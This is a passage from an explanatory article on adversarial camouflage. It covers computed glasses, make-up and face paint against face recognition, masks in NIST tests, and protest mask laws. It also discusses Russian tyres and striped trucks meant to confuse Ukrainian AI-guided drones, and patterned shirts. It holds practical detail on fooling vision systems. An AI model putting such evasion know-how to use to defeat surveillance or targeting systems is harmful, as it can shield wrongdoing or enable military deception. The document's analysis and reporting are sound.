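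But if the database also holds Beth as (12, −5), the painted Anna has a similarity of 60/65 = 0.92 to Beth, and the system reports that Beth was there. Researchers call avoiding recognition as oneself "dodging", and being recognised as a chosen other person "impersonation". Anna only wanted to dodge, but whether she also implicated someone else depended on who was in the database, which a person in the street can't know.

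### Glasses for 22 cents

Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed glasses. They computed the colours of the frames by gradient descent, using 30 to 50 photographs of the intended wearer. They included small random movements and penalties for unprintable colours and abrupt changes, all of which the KU Leuven team later used for its patch. They printed the frames on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer, for about $0.22 a pair, and stuck them onto real glasses.

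The attack was white-box. The networks had learned to recognise either 10 or 143 people, and gave each a probability. Such a network always ranks someone first, so dodging here meant being identified as someone else. A police database search differs slightly because it can also return no match.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance and with a neutral expression. Against the network trained on 143 people, all three dodged recognition in every image. Against the smaller network, one succeeded in every image, another in 97 per cent and the third in none. The third was the only one of them who wore glasses in the training photographs, so the network may have associated glasses with him. Larger frames, covering 10 per cent of the image instead of 6, raised his success rate to 80 per cent.

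Impersonation was less reliable. The table shows how often the face recognition system identified each wearer as a randomly assigned person, first when that person only had to be the most probable match and then when the probability also had to exceed a threshold.

| Network | Person impersonated | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 people | A colleague | 88% | 75% |
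| 10 people | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 people | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The man who passed for Milla Jovovich was 41, so the software can make mistakes that no guard would make.

The physical test had no control with plain or randomly coloured frames, and there is some reason to think it needed one. In tests on Face++, a commercial recognition service, the team used edited photographs instead of people wearing glasses, and several randomly coloured pairs dodged recognition immediately. Impersonation took more work, but all four attempts succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries.

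### Make-up and face paint since then

Make-up can cover the whole face, unlike glasses. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) describes make-up that is computed to evade face recognition but looks ordinary. It was tested with two cameras set up like a real surveillance system. The system recognised bare-faced participants in 47.57 per cent of frames, participants with random natural-looking make-up in 33.73 per cent, and those with the computed make-up in 1.22 per cent. The attack was black-box, meaning that it did not require access to the internals of the recognition model.

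As with detection, though, a low recognition rate per frame adds up over many frames. If frames are independent, someone the system recognises in 1.22 per cent of them has a 71 per cent chance of being recognised at least once in 100 frames.

Make-up computed for one face does not help anyone else. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a single pattern that anybody could paint on. They used only stripes and chevrons, defined by nothing more than width, angle and colours. The program overlays a pattern on many faces at 40 per cent opacity, calculates the cosine similarity between the painted faces and photographs of the same people, and adjusts the pattern to lower that similarity. No stripe may be narrower than a sixteenth of the image, because fine stripes are hard to paint.

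The team computed patterns using four recognition models and tested them on ten. To see how the patterns would look on a real face, it used GPT-5.2 to paint them onto 92 photographs of 32 people. The best pattern, a set of chevrons, cut the models' average accuracy to 26 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for a random pattern.

Three painters then painted the patterns on 20 volunteers in water-based paint, which took 5 to 10 minutes each time. The team took 1,120 photographs in five poses at two distances, with and without paint. The table shows how accurately six of the models recognised photographs as showing the same person.

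| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Best computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| IResNet100 | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| IResNet18 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The computed pattern outperformed the random one by about 15 points on average, but by less than 2 points against IResNet18. All three transformer models kept an accuracy above 90 per cent.

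The gap between 26 and 80 per cent is another large loss between simulation and the physical world. Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute it partly to their test conditions, because the photographs were sharp and evenly lit and the models could easily tell 20 people apart. The paint lowered the similarity scores, but often not below the threshold. Several volunteers also couldn't unlock their phones, perhaps because unlocking requires a closer match.

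The team therefore expects the paint to work better when the system searches a very large database. That is plausible if the operator raises the threshold to avoid false matches. It is less plausible if the system gives an officer the 20 most similar faces, because a painted face can look much less similar to the person's stored photo and that photo can still be on the list.

Other recent designs need more equipment. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe ProjAttacker, a 2025 method that projects a computed pattern of light onto the face and requires a projector and controlled lighting. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) covers fabric masks printed with patterns that follow the contours of the face.

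Borsukiewicz and colleagues are frank about the competition. In most situations, they write, covering the face would give simpler and stronger anonymity.

### What an ordinary mask hides

The best measurements of how covering the face affects recognition come from the COVID-19 pandemic. NIST digitally added masks to photographs of travellers and tested whether algorithms could match them to unmasked photographs of the same people. In July 2020 it reported results for 89 algorithms from before the pandemic. The most accurate algorithms failed to match about 0.3 per cent of people without masks and about 5 per cent of people with them. Many algorithms that otherwise performed well failed to match 20 to 50 per cent of masked people.

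Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka tested 65 newer algorithms in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (November 2020). The median failure rate with masks was about 25 per cent lower than before the pandemic, and some developers had cut theirs to a tenth. The best algorithm still failed about 5 per cent of the time with the largest mask, which covered some 70 per cent of the face. That failure rate is high for border control, but a person wearing the mask to hide would still be recognised about 19 times out of 20.

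Masks that covered more of the nose caused more failures. For the median newer algorithm, a mask below the nose multiplied the failure rate by about 6, one worn normally by 20, and one that reached nearly to the eyes by 30. Wide masks caused about one and a half times as many failures as rounder ones. Black and red masks were harder for many algorithms than white or light blue ones, for reasons Ngan and colleagues could not explain.

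They also found that, with most algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common when both photographs showed masked faces. A police force that searched a collection of masked faces would therefore be much more likely to name the wrong person.

By December 2023 the best algorithm failed on only 0.60 per cent of masked faces, compared with 0.13 per cent for the best result without masks, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* (2023). Neurotechnology sells face recognition software and summarises NIST's test to advertise its own ranking, but the best algorithm was a competitor's. The mix of masks may differ from that in the 2020 test, so comparisons between the two are rough. Still, developers seem to have recovered most of the accuracy they lost to masks.

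These tests favour the software because the travellers were mostly looking at the camera, whereas a street camera films people from above, at a distance and in motion. The masks were also digital. Defense Daily reports that in an American government test in 2020 with 582 volunteers, the best algorithms identified everyone without a mask and 96 per cent of those with one. The cameras failed more often than the matching software. Their median rate of failing to take any photograph was 14 per cent for masked people and 6 per cent for the others.

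NIST did not test disguises that also cover the eyes, such as a balaclava with dark glasses. Software that recognises masked people relies on the area around the eyes, so if that is covered too, the camera records almost nothing to match. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016) notes that an investigator can paste parts of other faces over the covered areas to force the software to find a face, although this makes recognition less accurate.

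### Recognition by body, gait and clothing

Covering a face leaves most of the person in view. Person re-identification software converts a picture of the whole body into a vector and compares it with vectors from other cameras' footage. It mostly uses clothing, build and anything the person carries, so it works best within a single day. Gait recognition compares how people walk over a series of frames, including their stride length and arm swing, and can in principle still work after they change clothes.

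Neither method requires the person's name. If a masked protester came by train, re-identification may link them to station footage in which their face was bare, and face recognition can then supply the name. To avoid this, the protester would have to wear the mask for the whole journey or change clothes somewhere without a camera.

A pattern can disrupt re-identification as well. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a 2022 survey, cites an attack called advPattern that reduced how often the software's closest match showed the right person from 87.9 to 27.1 per cent. But this is one more pattern to compute and wear, and Harvey points out that each kind of recognition, including gait, needs its own design. Ngan and colleagues report a suggestion that someone who always wears the same patterned mask becomes easier to identify, and the same must be true of somebody with chevrons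 on their face.

### Laws against covering the face at protests

Harvey advised against masks partly because some cities ban them. In the United Kingdom, section 157 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence at some protests to wear or use an item that conceals one's own or somebody else's identity. The offence applies in public places within areas the police have designated. It came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Legit.ng's *UK Bans People From Wearing 1 Kind Of Item At Designated Areas*. The maximum penalty is a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both. A defendant can avoid conviction by showing that the item was for health, religious observance or work.

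Liberty, a civil liberties group, explains that an officer of at least the rank of inspector can designate an area for up to 24 hours if, among other conditions, they reasonably believe that a protest is or may be taking place. Police used the power in Newcastle, Tamworth and Portsmouth on 12 September 2026, according to UKNIP's *Police introduce new face-covering powers at protests across three UK cities*. Separate local restrictions began in Nottingham three days later. They are aimed at crime and intimidation in the city centre and carry £70 fines.

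France has had a harsher offence since 2019. Article 431-9-1 of its Penal Code applies to anyone who deliberately hides all or part of their face without a legitimate reason, in or right beside a demonstration where disorder occurs or is likely. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €15,000, and the police don't have to designate an area first.

The British government argues in its factsheet on the Act that some protesters cover their faces to avoid criminal liability. GB News' *Protesters who climb on national memorials to face prison* describes a gap in the older law that let protesters take off their masks when an officer told them to, then put them back on in another area. The outlet also quotes Dal Babu, a former chief superintendent in London, who welcomes the Act because some demonstrators use anonymity to attack the police.

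Liberty objects that the Act criminalises conduct that was never a crime before. Whetton (2025), writing in *Legislating against concealing identity at protests* while the Act was still a bill, sees potential conflicts with the rights to free expression and assembly in Articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments may limit both rights, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. A designation makes this difficult because it applies to everyone in the area, including peaceful protesters who fear an employer or a foreign government.

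Avoiding face recognition is not one of the listed defences. A protester who wears a mask only to avoid it therefore seems to commit the offence, even if good software might still recognise them. It is less clear whether someone in face paint or printed glasses does. A court would have to decide whether paint is an "item", and whether it conceals a person's identity if any friend would still recognise them.

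## Striped trucks and tyre-covered aircraft in the war in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, Russian forces laid tyres on parked bombers in 2023 and painted black-and-white stripes on trucks in 2026. Neither measure does much to hide the target from people, and there is no sign that a program computed either design. If the designs work, they do so by making the target look unfamiliar, as the Marines' somersaults did, rather than in the way computed clothing does.

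### Tyres on parked bombers

Satellite pictures from late August 2023 show tyres on bombers at Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. The War Zone, a defence news site, identified at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on top of the fuselage and, on some of the Tu-95s, along the wings.

The purpose of the tyres isn't clear from the pictures. According to Ukrinform's *Russia covering aircraft with car tires will unlikely protect them from drones*, a NATO official told CNN that the alliance thought the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft against drones. Francisco Serra-Martins, whose company's drones Ukraine has used, said the tyres might reduce the aircraft's heat signature, although infrared cameras would still show the aircraft.

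*Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (The War Zone, 2024) gives another explanation. Some missiles carry a seeker, a camera that compares the view ahead with stored pictures of the target, and tyres could stop the two from matching. Ukraine had just adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land, reportedly with an infrared seeker of this kind. It had also begun to receive Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which use such seekers too, according to the article. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits protection against drones, which had attacked the base many times before the tyres appeared.

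Russian forces also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to produce a false detection and draw weapons onto empty concrete.

### What Moore said about the tyres

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion on 13 September 2024 that with tyres on top of the wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). She was describing distribution shift. In pictures taken from above, most wings are smooth and evenly coloured, so a model trained on such pictures may depend on features that tyres break up.

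Moore described the tyres' effect on vision models and didn't mention Russian intentions, so The War Zone overstated her remarks when it reported that she had confirmed the tyres' purpose. In DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants 'self-service' computer vision for warfighters*, Michael Foster, Central Command's chief data officer, said only that defeating AI was the "presumed" point. Neither official gave a detection rate.

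Preligens (2023), which sells software for analysing satellite images, announced that its AI detected the tyre-covered Tu-95s at Engels "without difficulty". The announcement was an advertisement and gave no figures, but it doesn't necessarily contradict Moore. If each pixel of a satellite image covers 30 centimetres, a tyre is only about two pixels wide, while the wings of a Tu-95 span about 167. A missile or drone close to the aircraft records the tyres in much more detail.

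Ukrainian drones reached tyre-covered aircraft on 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had smuggled more than 100 cheap drones into Russia and launched them near air bases from adapted shipping containers. *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (Hancock, 2025) describes drones closing in on bombers, many with tyres on their wings. Two other drones landed on the radar domes of A-50 surveillance aircraft, one covered with tyres and the other with what looked like sandbags.

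UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that Ukraine used a museum of long-range bombers in Poltava to train the drones' AI to recognise aircraft and strike them where it would do the most damage. If the AI found the targets, the tyres did not stop it. But the drones sent back video, so human pilots may have done most of the steering. The SBU selected the four minutes of footage it released, and it had little reason to include drones that missed.

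### Stripes on trucks

The Ukrainian site Defense Express reported a striped KamAZ truck on 30 May 2026, according to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. More pictures soon appeared on social media. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) identified KamAZ and Ural trucks with two kinds of pattern, one of fairly straight, zebra-like stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck's outside, including the wheels and tyres. The white is clearly paint, but the dark areas may be black paint, the standard very dark green, or both.

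The photographs don't show how many trucks have stripes, who ordered them or what they are for. A Russian military blogger captioned one picture "An attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones", according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026). James Patton Rogers, an expert on drone warfare at Cornell University, told the article's reporters that the aim was "almost certainly" to complicate targeting.

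This inference is stronger than the one about the tyres. Tyres might absorb some of a blast, but stripes offer no physical protection and make a truck easier for people to see. The stripes also appeared just as Ukrainian drones with trained vision models began destroying trucks in large numbers.

### The Hornet drones

Ukraine calls these attacks "middle strikes" because they hit targets well behind the front but not deep inside Russia. The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* reports attacks on trucks, fuel tankers, railway wagons and vessels up to 150 miles behind the front. The number of middle strikes quadrupled between February and May 2026, according to Vesti.bg, which cites The Telegraph. In May, the monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles.

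One of the main weapons is the Hornet, a polystyrene drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. Its American manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, belongs to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. Reported prices range from about $4,600 to $6,000. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI helps such drones operate despite jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026).

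The manufacturer publishes few details, but Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says the developers trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. He told the BBC that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornets towards a rough target area and let the AI direct them to vehicles (BBC report summarised in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

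Russian analysts have also examined the wreckage and found that the Hornet follows supply roads, often only 5 metres above the ground, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym*. It aims with two cameras from about half a kilometre away, locks onto the target and strikes at 200 km/h, so the final approach lasts about nine seconds.

### Why unfamiliar paint might work

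According to RFE/RL, obvious cues for a detector trained on pictures of Russian vehicles include forest-green paint and the letter Z that Russian forces paint on them. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the outlet that if the training images include no striped trucks, the stripes "would certainly have an effect" on the detector's performance. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, also thinks the stripes may be more effective than many people realise, because they push the trucks "out of distribution".

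Their argument makes it likely that the stripes have some effect but doesn't establish how large it is. Paint doesn't change many of a truck's features, such as its outline, its shadow and its position on a road, so a detector that depends mainly on these would lose little accuracy. Training a detector on images of trucks covered in mud, snow or netting would also make it less dependent on green paint.

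The effect of the stripes also depends on distance. Suppose a drone's camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees. At 500 metres, a truck 8 metres long, seen from the side, is about 27 pixels long, and a stripe 20 centimetres wide is less than one pixel. The camera blends the black and white into grey, so the detector receives an image of a plain, paler truck. At 100 metres, the stripe is about three pixels wide and clearly visible, but by then a Hornet at full speed is less than two seconds from impact. A lens with a narrower angle of view would show the stripes from farther away. Broad stripes would also be visible from farther away than fine ones, which would make them a safer choice for the truck's crew.

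### What dazzle paint did for ships

Most reports compare the trucks to the "dazzle" ships of the First World War. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle in 1917 to reduce losses to German submarines. It left a ship visible, but its strongly contrasting shapes broke up the ship's form, which made it harder for an officer at a periscope to judge the ship's distance, speed and course.

These judgements mattered because torpedoes of that period ran straight, so the officer had to aim at where the ship would be. If a torpedo took 60 seconds to arrive and the officer misjudged the ship's speed by 2 knots, or about 1 metre per second, the ship would be about 62 metres from the expected place. A torpedo aimed at the middle of a 120-metre ship would then just miss.

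A drone that tracks its target corrects its course all the way to impact, so it doesn't need an accurate early estimate of the truck's speed. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* reports that Ukrainian analysts dismiss the striped trucks for similar reasons. They say that dazzle worked against optical rangefinders only for large, distant ships, and that machine vision works on entirely different principles.

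The new stripes are supposed to stop software from recognising a truck as a truck, as Infobae explains in a reprint of an article from The Economist. Critics are right that the original mechanism doesn't carry over, but that isn't a good argument against the stripes, because Humphreys' explanation doesn't depend on misjudged speed or distance.

### Recognising a truck and following pixels

The stripes can only interfere with software that recognises types of object, and some drones don't use such software. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a demonstration he saw in Ukraine earlier that year. A pilot chose a target and took his hands off the controls, and the drone flew itself into the target. The software locked onto some pixels and kept the drone centred on them, without using sophisticated machine learning.

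A simple version of such software saves a small piece of the picture around the chosen point, then searches each new frame for the piece that matches it best. It works the same way whether the pixels show a truck or a tree. The software isn't trained on images, so unfamiliar paint can't disrupt it in the way that Humphreys describes.

Stripes may even help the software. Suppose the saved piece is a row of four pixels from a plain truck, each with a brightness of 60. If the software compares it with the row one pixel to the side, the difference is zero, so it can't tell the two positions apart. If the truck has stripes and the pixels are 200, 60, 200 and 60, the same shift changes every pixel by 140, so the software can easily reject the wrong position. It may still slip to the next matching stripe, because the pattern repeats. With stripes 20 centimetres wide, that would move the point of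 impact by 40 centimetres, which matters little on a truck 8 metres long.

The Hornet appears to combine the two methods. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" sequence in which AI may flag an object, an operator selects it and the drone then attacks. Paint could disrupt the first step, when software searches the road for anything that resembles a military truck. It is much less likely to disrupt the last step if the drone only follows the selected pixels. If the drone keeps checking that its target is still a truck, the paint might make it break off the attack, but the manufacturer hasn't said which method it uses. Newdick also thinks the stripes are probably meant to prevent detection during the search rather than to disrupt the final approach.

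The tyres may also have been meant to confuse missiles that compare their view with stored pictures of a particular aircraft, a method that doesn't need a trained detector. Tyres could disrupt both kinds of system, but Moore's remark about vision models doesn't show how well the tyres work against image matching.

### Human operators and thermal cameras

The most common objection to the stripes is that they can't fool people. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative that develops military technology, told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human" and that AI may help with parts of the process. Some experts believe that the Hornet could find and attack targets without a human, and Janes describes its tracking system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a drone may be able to do things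 that its operators don't allow. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in deciding whether to attack.

The stripes could still protect a truck when a human must authorise each strike. Although an operator can reject the software's false detections, they can approve a strike on a truck it missed only if they notice the truck themselves. Whether they notice it depends on how closely they watch the video, and the Hornet's design could allow one operator to oversee several drones. An operator who divides their attention equally among five drones watches each for 12 seconds a minute. In the other 48 seconds, a drone at 100 km/h flies 1.3 kilometres, and the operator might miss a striped truck along the way.

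Newdick points out that striped trucks are far more conspicuous to a human observer than ordinary ones, so the paint only helps where Ukrainian operators are unlikely to see it, even through a drone's camera. According to The Economist, humans still pilot most combat drones remotely. A truck driving close to the front, where piloted drones are common, may therefore be safer in dark green.

Thermal cameras are another problem for the stripes. According to SOFX, Defense Express argues that an operator using one might not even notice the paint. This is broadly right, although the pattern might show up faintly in sunlight, as it did on the printed boards that Long and colleagues made for vehicle roofs. The camera would still pick up heat from the engine and exhaust.

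Whether the stripes work may depend on how the drone's software combines input from its cameras. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) lists this as a factor, along with the quality of the sensors and algorithms and whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature. If the software flags a truck when either a visible-light or a thermal camera detects it, stripes that confuse only the visible-light camera achieve little. The Hornet has two cameras, but the published accounts of its wreckage don't make clear whether one is thermal.

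### A patterned model car

No one appears to have published a measurement of how well the stripes work, in June or later in 2026. Pictures of destroyed striped trucks would not show this, because nobody outside the Russian army knows how many others got through. A useful test would be to fly the same drone past the same truck in plain green and in stripes, at the same distances and in the same light, and count how often the software flagged it.

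The nearest available evidence comes from a 1:20 model of a Chevrolet Impala. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) printed the model and covered parts of it with different textures. They filmed it on a turntable, once from level with the car and once from 20 degrees above it. The random texture was a grid of coloured blocks. They optimised the computed pattern against Faster R-CNN, so the results for the other five detectors measure how well it transfers to them. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector found the car at a threshold of 0.5.

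| Detector | Ordinary paint | Random texture | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5% | 44.3% | 1.1% |
| SSD | 84.1% | 95.5% | 70.5% |
| DETR | 80.7% | 69.3% | 20.5% |
| DINO | 58.0% | 45.5% | 12.5% |
| DDQ | 78.4% | 70.5% | 14.8% |

The random texture is the better guide to improvised stripes, because nobody arranged its blocks to fool a detector. It lowered detection by about 6 percentage points on average, but it had no effect on Faster R-CNN and made the car easier for SSD to find. An unfamiliar surface alone therefore had a small and unreliable effect in this test. The computed pattern, which was optimised against a detector, lowered detection by 53 points on average.

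The test is a weak substitute for testing the trucks themselves. All the percentages are multiples of 1/88, so the team probably scored 88 frames per texture, which is too few for a difference of a few percentage points to mean much. The random blocks also didn't cover the whole car, while the Russian paint extends even to the tyres. The camera angles are more realistic than they might seem, because a drone 5 metres above a road views a distant truck almost from the side.

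The training data differ even more. The detectors in the experiment were trained on the COCO photographs, which show few cars from above. In Liu and colleagues' simulated images, accuracy dropped rapidly once the camera was more than 45 degrees above the horizontal, and from overhead a detector repeatedly labelled the car "cell phone". A model trained on thousands of hours of military footage should do much better from above. It might also depend more on military colours, which would make it more vulnerable to stripes than the detectors in the table.

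Russian soldiers could not easily paint a computed pattern by hand. Liu and colleagues' method includes a step that keeps the flat print from stretching on the car's curved surfaces. Without this step, Faster R-CNN found the car in 45.5 per cent of frames instead of 9.1, and YOLOv3 in 79.5 per cent instead of 1.1, even though the distortions were hard to see. Printed sheets would reproduce the pattern more accurately than brushes, but mud, dents and a loose canvas cover could also distort it.

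The designers would also need a model to optimise against. Russian analysts have plenty of Hornet wreckage, and if they recovered a working copy of its vision model, they could attempt a white-box attack. There is no public sign that they have recovered one. Without it, the designers would have to optimise against a different model and rely on the pattern transferring to the Hornet's.

### Retraining as a response

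Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only for a short time. He says Ukraine would need to retrain its model on thousands of images of striped trucks, after which Russia could change the pattern and the cycle would start again. A second, swirling pattern has appeared, which may be an early sign of this cycle.

Moore had described the same race in 2024. She said that if retraining takes six months and the enemy puts something other than tyres on the wings the next day, engineers spend a lot of time on computer vision for very little gain. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics do. At the time, Central Command was looking for tools that would let its own analysts build a new vision model within seven days.

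How useful the paint is depends on how quickly Russia can change it and how quickly Ukraine can respond. Suppose Russia changes the pattern every 14 days and each new pattern completely fools the old model. If Ukraine needs seven days to collect images, retrain the model and update its drones, the paint works half of the time. If Ukraine needs one day, the paint works about 7 per cent of the time, and if it needs six months, the paint always works. Russia probably can't change the stripes as quickly as it can rearrange tyres, because repainting a fleet of trucks takes more work than putting new objects on a few parked bombers.

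Ukraine may also be able to prepare for patterns that don't exist yet. Newdick notes that developers can train models quickly on simulated images, though he thinks it is unclear how hard endless variations would be to deal with. Developers could cover 3D models of trucks with thousands of random patterns, so that the detector learns to rely on shape instead of paint. This should work better against improvised stripes than against patterns computed to fool the retrained model. Retraining may not remove the weakness completely, since it reduced misses only modestly in the tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues.

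Retraining could also make striped trucks easier for a detector to find than plain ones. Newdick suggests teaching drones to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like that and any striped truck would almost certainly be Russian.

The Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep trying new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adjusting to it, but he would not comment on the details. He told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster. This may be true, but a government spokesman would probably say the same if the stripes were working well.

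Later commentary hasn't settled the matter. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026), who now runs a company that makes decoys, draws on his experience in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. He expects an imitation of a military signature to be most likely to work when a system first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise it as fake. He says that he is proposing this effect of deception on automated classifiers and has not observed it.

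### The risk to civilian trucks

Civilians also use some of the roads where Hornets search for targets. De Cubber warns that developers have to limit what a military model learns to recognise, so that a model trained to find military buses does not also flag school buses.

Stripes make it harder to tell military trucks from civilian ones, because KamAZ also sells trucks to civilian hauliers, and paint and markings are among the few differences between military and civilian trucks of the same model. A detector trained to ignore paint would find more disguised military trucks, but it would have to rely on shape, which the civilian trucks share. Fuel tankers, which Aktuálně.cz describes as the Hornets' main targets, are even harder to tell apart, because a tanker that supplies an army can look the same as one that supplies filling stations.

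When most trucks on a road are civilian, a small increase in the false positive rate can greatly increase the proportion of flagged trucks that are civilian. Suppose 1,000 civilian trucks and 50 military ones use a road in a day. At first, the detector flags 45 of the military trucks and 1 per cent of the civilian ones, so 10 of the 55 flagged trucks, or 18 per cent, are civilian. Stripes then reduce the number of military trucks it flags to 25. The developers broaden the detector until it flags 45 again, but it now also flags 4 per cent of the civilian trucks, so 40 of the 85 flagged trucks, or 47 per cent, are civilian.

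The developers can reduce this risk by adding striped trucks to the training images as a separate category, instead of teaching the detector to ignore paint in general. Few civilian trucks have black-and-white stripes down to their tyres, although a van with a boldly printed wrap might come close. This works only until the pattern changes. Lowering the confidence threshold is quicker and works against any pattern, but it lets through weak detections of every kind of vehicle.

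Human authorisation matters more for this problem than for missed trucks, because an operator can leave a flagged civilian truck alone if the picture is clear enough and there is enough time. Nine seconds is not long to decide whether a tanker is military, though the software may flag it well before the final approach. An operator would also have many more such decisions to make when supervising several drones, with almost half of the flagged trucks civilian.

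Russian commentators have used this risk as an accusation. *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Feshchuk, 2026) quotes Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, as saying that the Hornet's machine vision could lead it to hit a bus full of civilians. Kuzyakin gives no evidence that this has happened, and the article appeared on a Russian state news site. But the risk he describes is similar to the one De Cubber raised, and the Russian army increases it by disguising military trucks on roads that civilians use.

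## Shirts and car wraps offered to the public

Civilians can also buy patterns meant to confuse trained detectors. Three well-known projects are a printed shirt by the German artist Simon Weckert, knitwear from the Italian company Cap_able, and patterns for clothes and cars by Bill Swearingen, an American cybersecurity executive. All three have fooled some software, but none of the makers appears to have published how often the patterns work on street cameras.

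### Weckert's shirt

Weckert presented his shirt in August 2026, the same month a trial of AI video surveillance began at Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground stop in Berlin. According to MWN Lifestyle (2026), which cites the broadcaster Tagesschau, the software looks for dangerous situations and behaviour and does not recognise faces. In *Digital Camouflage* (2026), Weckert objects that software can detect a punch only by also classifying harmless gestures such as hugging and dancing, so it analyses everyone.

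Simon Weckert's shirt has blurred, flowery shapes in green and pink and costs about $77, according to NDTV. Weckert generated the pattern with the open-source code for AdvTexture, the repeating texture that Hu and colleagues designed in 2022. Weckert says in Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* that he kept adjusting the pattern until the detector's confidence fell sharply.

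His fairly narrow claim is that, in his own tests, a YOLO detector stopped registering the wearer as a person. He says the result depends on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and he makes no claim about any government system. He gives no success rate. He also doesn't name the version of YOLO, which matters because the KU Leuven patch hid people from YOLOv2 but hardly affected recent versions.

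Weckert documented the shirt at Kottbusser Tor, and his demonstration footage shows a detector labelling every passer-by except the wearer. The detector is a generic open-source one, so the footage does not test the police cameras, though a viewer could easily think it does. Some of the other images on his page are labelled as AI-generated.

In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, Koebler (2026) describes testing the shirt in front of a camera connected to a large screen. The software drew a green box around him and labelled it "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he moved the shirt away. He repeated this with the same result.

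Koebler's account is good evidence that the pattern can affect a live detector and that Weckert did not just edit a video. But this was a demonstration of the shirt, not a test against a camera installed by police or a shop. Koebler also held the shirt up instead of wearing it, so it worked more like the KU Leuven board than like clothing. He describes no control, such as a plain shirt held the same way. In the KU Leuven tests, a patch of random noise hid few people, so blocking the view of part of the body probably doesn't explain what he saw on its own, although a shirt is bigger than that patch.

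Some coverage claims much more than Weckert does. Dezeen opens by calling the shirt undetectable by AI video systems, although the only test it describes used YOLO. MWN Lifestyle warns that headlines about disappearing from all AI cameras overstate what Weckert has shown.

The shirt is hard to test by wearing it at Kottbusser Tor. The police software is meant to react to dangerous behaviour, so someone who crosses the square without causing an alarm can't tell whether the shirt worked, because ordinary clothes would give the same result. Weckert says the authorities are keeping the manufacturer's name secret, which also prevents outsiders from buying and testing the same software.

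### Cap_able's knitwear

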